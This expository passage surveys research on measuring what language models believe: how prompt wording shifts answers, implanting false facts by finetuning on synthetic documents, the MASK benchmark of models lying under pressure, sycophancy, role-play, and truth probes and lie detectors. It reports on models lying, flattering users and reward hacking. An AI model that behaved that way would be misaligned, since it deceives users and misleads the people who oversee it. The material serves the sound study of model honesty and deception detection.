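Researchers can also change the words that lead up to an answer. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, inserted 50 expressions after quiz questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and let the model continue. None of the expressions gives information about the answer, so a model that always gave its best guess would be equally accurate after each one.

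GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. On questions about capitals, its accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other expressions. GPT-4's accuracy differed by only about 3 percentage points between hedges and phrases such as "I'm certain".

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models were copying how people write. On question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. A confident phrase may therefore have led the model to continue the text as if a person asking for help had written it, without changing the model's degrees of belief. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation, because Zhou and colleagues did not train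 a model on text in which people use these phrases differently.

Inserted percentages were no more reliable. GPT-3 answered 57% of the questions in one quiz correctly after "I'm 90% sure it's", and it was usually less accurate after "100%" than after "90%". In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from the training text, only three expressed complete certainty, and many were phrases such as "I'm not 100% sure". Writing "90% sure" into a prompt is therefore a poor way to give a model a credence of 0.9. The wording can also change how often the model gives each answer, and evaluators sometimes use that frequency as a measure of belief.

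### Testing a model's definition of a new word

A newly invented word avoids these associations. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to Gemma 3 4B. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers called its embedding. They trained only the new embeddings and froze every other weight, so the model's stored knowledge could not change.

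For each word, they used 2,100 examples in which the prompt asked for an answer of that kind and the response had some feature, such as brevity, flattery or being wrong. Then they asked the model what the word meant and tested its explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. If the ordinary model scores $b$ on a feature, the training examples score $t$ and the model with the new prompt scores $x$, the explanation reproduces

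$$\frac{x-b}{t-b}$$

of the intended change. Over seven features, the new words themselves reproduced 92% of the change on average, the long explanations 83% and the best single synonyms 39%. The explanation of the word for wrong answers worked even better than the word, at 127% against 103%. But for a word that made the model use "like" more often, the explanation managed only 32%, compared with 103% for the word.

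Some of the model's synonyms would puzzle a person. It gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the model's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and another Google model's responses also got shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Other odd synonyms may come from the method, since each embedding started as a copy of an ordinary word's. The embedding for the word that meant using "like" started as a copy of the one for "single", and the model's synonyms for that word included "solitary" and "lone".

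The long explanations were not entirely the model's own work, because a stronger model condensed the first model's answers to 12 questions into a single instruction. The new words were also used to request a style of answer, and the model could read them but not write them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can sometimes describe a convention it has learned, but it doesn't show that a model can describe how it expresses its own credences.

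An evaluator could apply the test to uncertainty words. If a model translates "likely" as 80%, she can replace "a side effect is likely" with "there is an 80% chance of a side effect" in a set of prompts and check whether its advice changes. A change would be evidence against the translation.

### Implanting a fact

In the second half of the two-way experiment, the evaluator needs to change what a model has reason to believe without changing how it expresses belief. She could put a passage in the prompt, but the model may repeat the passage without accepting it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with editing the part of the network that stores a fact and with training the model on invented documents.

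They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For the training method, they wrote a description of a world in which the fact was true, had a language model produce 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and mixed these with as many ordinary web pages. One set taught that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then applied three kinds of test:

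- **Generality.** They gave the model tasks that depend on the fact but don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** They told the model to doubt its training, asked it to criticise a text containing the false fact, or had another model argue against it.
- **Internal representation.** They checked whether probes classified the false fact as true.

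Prompting and training on the documents both affected related tasks, but only the effects of training usually survived a challenge. Longer reasoning made little difference to the trained models. Direct editing did poorly throughout. The most implausible facts remained fragile even after training. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it in physics problems but could identify it as an error in someone else's text.

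One of the researchers' challenges to the model, "You were just finetuned on something false", is itself evidence, and a model that believed it would have a good reason to change its mind. If the model then gives up the false fact, that doesn't prove it never believed it. Comparing the methods is more informative, because the trained models received the same warning and mostly kept to the false fact.

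Stricter probes could still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the model disbelieved the falsehoods. The invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe might detect traces of that style. Their behavioural scores count how many answers fit the false fact, so the scores can't distinguish a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.85.

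Training documents can teach a model a way of talking as well as a fact. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) therefore reports checking that its documents described what the authorities reward and not how AI models respond, since a model could copy those responses. In the paper's early experiments, training reliably changed answers to direct questions but often did not change behavior on tasks.

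Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that the change can also spread to unrelated claims. They trained chat models on documents that mentioned invented companies and products, then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional. The probability that Qwen3-14B gave to "real" for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film Blade Runner, rose from 3% to 53%, although the company was unrelated to the documents. The model may have come to believe the company was real, or it may have become more likely to write "real" about anything. Without unrelated items for comparison, an evaluator could mistake this wider tendency for a belief in the target fact.

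The problem is partly avoidable. Nutter and colleagues found much less of it when they trained the pretrained model and then added the resulting change in weights to the chat model. Starting each document with a tag, as Slocum and colleagues did, also removed much of the problem.

A model can pass behavioural tests for an implanted belief without that belief influencing what it learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in other ways, but telling them during training that the exploits are acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented the exploits as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it was trained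 to reward hack, its misbehaviour scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. Some of the misbehaviour was present before the reward-hacking training.

Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did carry over to later behaviour, so Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn new associations more easily than they replace old ones. Their result is a good reason not to treat the depth tests as conclusive. It is weaker evidence that the model lacked the belief, because how training spreads from one behaviour to another need not depend on what a model believes. The message was also partly a value judgment, and accepting one may differ from believing a fact about cakes.

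### Belief and pressure in MASK

The MASK benchmark keeps the facts fixed and changes the model's incentive to state them. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 examples, each about a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluators give the model a pressure prompt, such as a request for a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood.
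2. In neutral prompts, they ask about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions.
3. A language model converts each response into an answer to the claim, or marks it as giving no clear answer.
4. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief $B$. The example counts as a lie if the statement under pressure, $S$, is a clear answer that differs from $B$.

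The last step does not use the true answer. In the 2025 results for ten leading models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Later models can do better, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports high honesty scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

MASK assumes that its neutral prompt removes any reason to misreport. Repeating the question tests whether an answer is stable, but a trained habit can be as stable as a belief. If developers have taught a model to repeat an official figure that it doubts, it will give that figure every time, and MASK will record it as the model's belief. If the model then states its real view under pressure, MASK will classify that as a lie.

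Random variation can also look like lying. A model that answers "above 5%" in 80% of runs, whatever the prompt, has about a 51% chance of giving that answer three times in a row. Its next answer will still differ 20% of the time. The indirect questions should reveal some of these cases. An evaluator could measure the rest by asking the neutral question again and counting how often the answer changes without any pressure.

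Ren and colleagues checked their labels by asking GPT-4o, after it had responded under pressure, whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. This gives the method some support, but the answers are also reports from the same model, and relying on them requires a similar assumption that the pressure has gone.

MASK also judges only one claim per example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that a language model reading whole conversations often flagged lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest, because the lies were about something other than the claim MASK judged. According to the paper, this matters less for comparing models than for identifying particular lies.

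### When the instruction counts as evidence

Ren and colleagues avoided pressure prompts with phrases such as "new evidence suggests", because these might change the model's belief as well as its statement. This risk is hard to eliminate. A request to answer "as a cautious doctor" may suggest that the patient is at risk, and a long series of swapped labels may suggest that the usual definitions are wrong. In one type of MASK example, the prompt supplies the facts, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that these examples have no neutral belief question. The evaluators have to assume that the model believes what the prompt tells it.

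As a control in the drug example, the evaluator could explain the reversed scale, then cancel it and ask for an ordinary percentage. If model C answered 30 instead of its original 60, the explanation probably changed its estimate or confused it in some lasting way. If it answered 60 again, it probably had trouble using the reversed scale.

### When a model plays a role

Giving a model a character seems like a convenient way to change what it says without changing the evidence. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false claim that an invisible ether carries light. The researchers wrote such claims into the model's side of the conversation as if it had already made them, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts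 disagree."

After training on 300 in-character answers for each role, Llama 3.3 70B defended 14.2% of the false claims that its character would have believed and 64.9% of the true ones. Both kinds of claim suited the character and were challenged in the same way, so the difference suggests that the model was still using its modern knowledge. It often gave up the false claim while continuing to speak as the character. Probes also showed little change in how it represented these claims.

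More thorough character training had a larger effect. Llama defended more of the false claims (62.3%) and reasoned from such claims 70.1% of the time. It also became more likely to deny modern truths. Sturgeon and colleagues see this as the start of a change in the model's worldview, although the network's internals changed less than its behaviour.

Lampinen and colleagues found that adopting a role during a conversation can have a large effect inside a model, even without training. They replayed a conversation in which a model made mystical claims about chakras. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The internal signal that had separated true answers from false ones also reversed for the chakra questions. When Gemma read a debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the signal reversed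 each time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play, since a real change of belief would be unlikely to reverse at every turn.

That is a reasonable interpretation of the debate, but a single lasting shift is harder to classify. An evaluator could end the role, ask the question again neutrally and see whether the old answer returns. This test works only if the model can answer outside any role. Sturgeon and colleagues cite the view that a language model is always selecting some character to play, including when it answers as a helpful assistant. If so, MASK's neutral prompts reveal what the assistant character claims to believe, and attributing that belief to the model requires a further argument.

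## Reading truth and belief from activations

The tests described so far rely on what a model writes or might write, so its conventions of expression and reporting policies can affect the results. With a probe, an evaluator can instead run the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" through the model and read its activations without asking for an answer. If the activations show whether the model takes the sentence to be true, she may not need to interpret its words. But she has to make sure that the probe is not detecting something else that true sentences tend to have in common.

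### How researchers train a truth probe

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers collect sentences that they know to be true or false, and label them 1 or 0.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer. They usually take the last token, because only that position has received information from the whole sentence.
3. They adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay the same.
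4. They test the probe on new sentences, preferably about a different subject.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a common type of probe, which computes

$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for a sentence, $\mu$ is the average over the training sentences, and $w$ is the list of numbers found in training. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the closer $p$ is to 1. If $w$ separates true sentences from false ones, researchers call it a truth direction. A simpler method, the mass-mean probe, finds a direction by subtracting the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found mass-mean probes reasonably accurate, though fitted linear probes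 did better. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

In an influential early experiment published in 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell wrote or generated 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and inventions. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of a Meta model, OPT-6.7B. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test subject. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that a single direction in the activations was often enough for this task, and that it carried over between topics.

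### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on a larger Meta model, LLaMA 30B. The probes classified 69% to 97% of the statements on an unseen subject correctly. The original statements contained few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in this table cover three layers near the end of the network:

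| Subject | Original sentences | Negated sentences, none in training | Negated sentences, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data also included the original versions of the test sentences. A probe that could classify "The earth orbits the sun" still did little better than chance on such sentences when "not" was added.

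An accuracy of 37% is well below chance, so the probes were still responding to something in the sentences. They may have detected that "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, since these words appear in both the original sentence and its negation.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied to this result in *Truth is universal* (2024). They found one direction in the activations that separates true from false sentences whether or not they contain "not", and a second that also separates them but flips sign when they contain "not". A probe trained only on sentences without "not" mixes the two directions. Their classifier took both into account and correctly classified 94% of simple statements.

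Poulis and colleagues followed the two directions through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. By the middle layers it ranked them well, and the direction unaffected by "not" had become the stronger of the two. An evaluator who probes too early a layer can therefore mistake a trace of the wording for a judgment of truth. This doesn't explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed some of the last layers. Their model was older, and their more flexible probes may have fit an accidental pattern more easily.

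### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers can label only sentences whose truth they know, and if they share a mistaken belief, a probe trained on their labels will learn the mistake. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Part of the appeal, according to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, was that such a method might be less likely to recover merely "what a human would say".

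Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", to remove the trace of the final word. A probe then gives the two texts the numbers $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises the average of this loss:

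$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term enforces the complement rule. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after correcting for their tendency to favour one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When prompts to one model, UnifiedQA, began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations apparently kept information that the misleading prompt had removed from the answers.

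But the loss does not show which answer is true. If a probe gives a pair 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01. Changing the sign of every number in the probe turns its output $p$ into $1-p$, so the pair gets 0.1 and 0.9 and the loss is still 0.01. The two losses are equal only when the pair adds up to 1. Otherwise the original loss slightly favours lower numbers, a bias that later work corrected. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with both signs and kept the better result, so no probe could score below 50%. They also suggested using conjunctions to identify the true side. A true sentence joined to a false one by "and" is false, so these conjunctions should fall in the false group.

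When applied to a model's reports, the complement rule did not determine how far the scale was stretched. With activations, it does not even determine which end of the scale means "true".

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for those with it. Every pair contains one sentence of each kind, so a detector for "not" satisfies both parts of the loss.

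### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this weakness is general. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with a value of 1 or 0. Define a probe by

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h.$$

The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the probe's CCS loss is exactly zero even though the probe is unrelated to truth.

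The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training might still find a probe that tracks truth first, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what it finds in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes identified the random word with 100% accuracy. Other methods that use no labels failed in much the same way, which suggests that they all find whichever feature is most prominent.

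In a second experiment, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. This result is less clear because the prompt also called Alice an expert with whom everyone agrees, so a model could reasonably treat her opinion as evidence.

A third experiment described a character, Alice, instead of stating an opinion about each case. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk by one of the researchers on the same work, describes her as an anti-capitalist who never answers correctly about companies but is right about everything else. About half of the CCS probes learned to predict Alice's answers. In a separate post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues said they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to directly help make AI systems safe.

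### How far truth probes generalise

More recent experiments mostly use labels again and test how well a probe works beyond the sentences it was trained on. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but the same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying (chance is 0.5).

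The first was sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again with an introduction in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. But a user's doctorate in mathematics is some evidence that their answer to a mathematics question is right. The model may sometimes have changed its belief, and a probe that found no lie in those cases would have been correct.

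For the second kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements broke that instruction, so Ying and colleagues labelled them as lies. A probe should score near 0 on these labels if it tracked literal truth and near 1 if it tracked obedience to the prompt, so a score of about 0.55 fits neither.

A probe trained on every kind of statement and lie together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the network contains some directions that work for every kind of truth and others that work for only one. This explains how earlier studies could find both wide transfer and sharp failures. But they also suggest that the general direction might be a mixture of several narrow ones, in which case a probe that succeeds on every type it was trained on could still fail on a new one.

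Poulis and colleagues found that probes also fail when a sentence takes several steps to check. Probes trained on single facts about cities worked on negations and on two facts joined by "and". They did much worse on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", with a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. Even probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. These models had only 2 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers didn't compare the probes with the models' answers. The models may have had no firm belief about the harder sums for a probe to find.

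The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one for the bare sentence. A model that has just read "Answer:" is about to write a word such as "Yes", and a probe at that point may be detecting that word. If so, the probe is much less independent of the model's way of expressing itself than it seems.

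In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and applied eight existing probes to 8,916 of the models' responses. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. When only the false answers come from the conspiracy theorist, a probe can do well just by detecting the character.

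Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 models with hidden beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning and in their behaviour on other tasks. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the models with hidden beliefs, the probes' performance dropped sharply. Only a language model that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The selection criteria partly explain its success, because Cooney included only beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

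### What a successful probe may be tracking

On ordinary test sentences, truth is hard to separate from other properties. "Paris is in France" is true, most people would say it, a reliable text would endorse it, and it is a common thing to write. "Paris is in Australia" is none of these. A probe that tracked any one of the four properties would classify both sentences correctly. Other sentences can tell the properties apart:

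| What the probe tracks | "We use only 10% of our brains" | "Erbium has the atomic number 68" | "The moon is made of glass", in a story that says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, as the model judges it | low | high | low |
| What people would say | high | middling | low |
| What the text endorses | low | high | high |
| How common the sentence is | high | low | low |

(For the first two sentences, the third row assumes that the text comes from a reliable writer.)

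Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely" to test whether truth probes detect only how probable text is. It contains text with no factual content, labelled by whether the model assigns a token high or low probability. If a probe trained on this dataset could also separate true statements from false ones, truth probes might be detecting only probability. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on "likely" and found that one version was better than another at separating true statements from false ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the better version captures something about truthful output. The result could also mean that the true statements tested were more probable than the false ones.

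It is hard to rule out that a probe detects popular opinion instead of truth, because popular opinion can affect the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that Azaria and Mitchell's data includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If researchers label such sentences as true, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

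Experiments by Ying and colleagues give more direct evidence that probes can follow what a text presents as true. Probes trained on ordinary facts also classified statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although Frodo is fictional. The probes could still be tracking truth if the sentence is short for "in the novel, Frodo carried the ring", which is true. But that explanation doesn't work for Gemma's conversation about chakras, described above, in which the internal signal for truth reversed when the model took on a role.

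*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why a network would track whether a text is reliable. The researchers trained a small network on pairs of invented facts. In most pairs both facts were correct, and in the rest both were random, much as errors cluster in careless writing. A network can predict the second fact better if it uses the first to infer whether the text is reliable. The network developed a direction that separated true from false, like the one in large models. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a related view, that models sort the characters in their pretraining data into truthful and untruthful ones. A probe could then be detecting whether the supposed author is trustworthy, which usually agrees with whether the sentence is true.

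### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The requirements draw on decision theory and radical interpretation, but Herrmann and Levinstein think behaviour gives too little basis for attributing beliefs to language models, partly because a model has no real stake in a bet. However, researchers can inspect and change every activation.

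**Accuracy** requires the readings to be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. This rules out probes that track irrelevant features, such as "Banana" or a missing "not". If the test includes popular misconceptions that the model can recognise, accurate readings are also evidence against the probe tracking what people would say. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this standard with the principle of charity, and argue that true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where the true claims are also the ones that scientists accept or that are easy to verify online. These properties may not coincide on open questions, such as whether string theory is right, where a reading of the model's beliefs would be most informative.

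**Coherence** requires the readings to be logically consistent, including across rewordings. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. Matching readings are evidence that the probe isn't tracking how common a sentence is, because two sentences with the same meaning can differ greatly in frequency.

Popular opinion can pass a coherence test. If 70% of people believe a claim and the other 30% believe its denial, the two shares add up to 1. As long as everyone has a definite and consistent view on every claim, the shares obey all the laws of probability. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly note that the probabilities of a sentence having and lacking a property such as "true and commonly believed" add up to 1. A consistent work of fiction can pass the test as well.

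**Uniformity** requires the same direction, read in the same way, to work on every subject. It excludes shortcuts that work on only one dataset, such as how often a city's name appears near a country's. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as a practical requirement, since only a uniform representation lets researchers read beliefs on subjects they didn't train the probe on. Uniformity alone is weak evidence of belief, because a signal for what a text's author would endorse could work just as well on every subject.

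**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. This excludes information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the output, which may include many traces of style and frequency. Marks and Tegmark tested for use by asking a model whether a statement was true or false and shifting its activations along their truth direction. This changed the probabilities of "True" and "False" accordingly. However, a direction that only controlled the choice between those two words would also pass this test.

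Herrmann and Levinstein describe a test that doesn't depend on the labels. A model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it chooses the newspaper, the representation is affecting its reasoning. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found some evidence of this kind of influence, as moving a premise along such a direction can also move the conclusion that depends on it. It also found that irrelevant context often changed the readings, which is a failure of coherence.

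Showing that a model uses a representation does not rule out that the representation tracks what the text endorses rather than what the model believes. A model writing lines for a conspiracy theorist has to keep track of what the character thinks, and it uses that information in every line.

The standards can also favour different directions in the same network. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along directions specific to one kind of truth, the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one rose by about 5% on average. Steering along a general direction, which worked for every kind of truth, lowered the odds by about 7%. The general direction did better on uniformity and the specific ones on use, so it isn't obvious which should count as the model's belief. The effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which suited the specific directions.

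A signal that tracks only what the current speaker endorses could meet all four standards if researchers tested it only on an assistant that is usually right. To rule out this possibility, they have to check the signal's accuracy in texts whose speakers are wrong, as von Klinski and colleagues did. If the signal fails this test, it remains unclear whether the model has a belief of its own apart from the character's.

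### "Must", "may" and the facts of a story

Even a reliable probe for belief would not show how a model chooses its uncertainty words. To find that out, an evaluator needs to know whether the network handles these words separately from the facts. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) studied this question using very simple stories.

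Eight open models from 2024 chose between words such as "must" and "may" in 150 stories. In a typical story, someone hides a toy in a red, a green or a blue box. If the text rules out red and green, the toy must be in the blue box. If it rules out only red, the toy may be in the blue box. The four smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, were right 51% to 72% of the time, and the four larger ones 80% to 95%. Earlier studies found that adults score 97% to 100% on similar tasks. All the models did better when the right word was "must".

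Qwen2-7B averaged 51.2% but got both versions of a story right only 2.4% of the time. It must have been right about exactly one version in almost every pair, which means it gave the same answer whether or not the evidence was conclusive.

In a second experiment, the models chose between "know", "believe" and "doubt" to describe facts in a story or what its characters thought. Even the larger models were right only 61% to 73% of the time, and no model got all eight statements right for more than 5.6% of the stories. The models did much better on facts than on beliefs.

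Li and colleagues conclude that models may express uncertainty badly because they have a poor grasp of uncertainty words. If so, a model could have a sensible credence and still choose the wrong word for it. The stories are simple enough to make this plausible, but the researchers did not check separately whether the models understood which boxes were still possible. They also inferred what the models knew from the models' answers rather than their activations, so the study can't show that a network encodes uncertainty words separately from truth.

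Researchers could help settle this by training a probe to detect whether a story leaves only one box open, then applying it to the stories in which a model wrongly writes "must". If the probe still showed two open boxes, the error would probably lie in the model's choice of word.

### Is a probe's output a credence?

A probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, which may not be the model's degree of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann make this point with an analogy. Someone forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite of what he says. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but they are not what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe is trained to give accurate outputs, and the model may not use the information in the way the probe does.

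With the usual training methods, a probe's best output for a given pattern of activations is the share of sentences with that pattern that are true, much as VOCAL assigns "likely" the share of "likely" answers that are correct. If the probe can't distinguish between 100 sentences and 60 of them are true, it should output 0.6 for each. But the model might be certain which 60 are true and store that information somewhere the probe doesn't read, in which case the 0.6 reflects only the probe's uncertainty. The output equals the model's credence only if the model is calibrated and the probe captures all the relevant information.

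The numbers from CCS are even harder to interpret, because the second term of its loss rewards extreme answers. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS could at best reveal which claims a model accepts, not how strongly it believes them.

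For the same reason, a model is not necessarily lying when a probe disagrees with its answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined why probes tend to be more accurate than a model's answers, a gap that had led some researchers to conclude that models lie. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, the probes were often just better calibrated when the model was uncertain. A probe trained on correct labels could have this advantage even if the model reported its beliefs sincerely.

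Claims with known odds would make a better test. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest including statements that no one could reasonably believe or disbelieve with confidence, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Credence in that claim should be about 0.5. An evaluator could also use claims about a lottery to correct the probe's scale, as she could with a model's reports.

She would still need to show that the model uses the number. She could shift the activations until the probe's output rises from 0.6 to 0.85, and offer the model the same bet before and after the shift, one worth accepting only if the probability is above 0.67. If the model declined before and accepted after, and did the same with bets on unrelated subjects, the output would be much more like a credence. She would also have to check that the shift had not just made the model sound more confident, since a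 network may have separate directions for the confidence it expresses.

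## How a network produces its statements of confidence

A network might have one signal for how likely its answer is to be right and another for how confident it will sound. If these are separate, an evaluator might be able to read the first without interpreting the model's words. Researchers have looked for the signal behind the model's stated confidence, traced where in the text it forms, and tested what else it predicts.

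### A direction for sounding unsure

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, searched for a direction in the activations that controls how much doubt a model expresses. They scored the doubt in an answer as 1 minus its decisiveness, the measure that Yona and colleagues used, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more doubt than "Bournemouth". To extract the direction, the researchers took four steps:

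1. They sampled several answers to each quiz question, using a prompt that encouraged the model to express uncertainty, and averaged the doubt in them.
2. They picked out the questions with the highest and the lowest averages.
3. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written any of its answer.
4. In each layer, they subtracted the average activations for the low-doubt questions from those for the high-doubt questions.

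Adding this direction to the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights made their answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them firmer. A direction taken from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

The researchers then compared expressed doubt with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. If models hedged whenever their answers were unstable, the correlation would be close to 1.

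| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Refusals probably account for part of the apparent separation between expression and uncertainty in the 0.05 figure. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 43% of the PopQA questions, compared with 5% and 9% on the other two sets, and consistent refusals express a lot of doubt but have almost no semantic entropy. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral and the larger Llama model refused similar shares of the PopQA questions (15% and 14%) but had correlations of 0.15 and 0.59.

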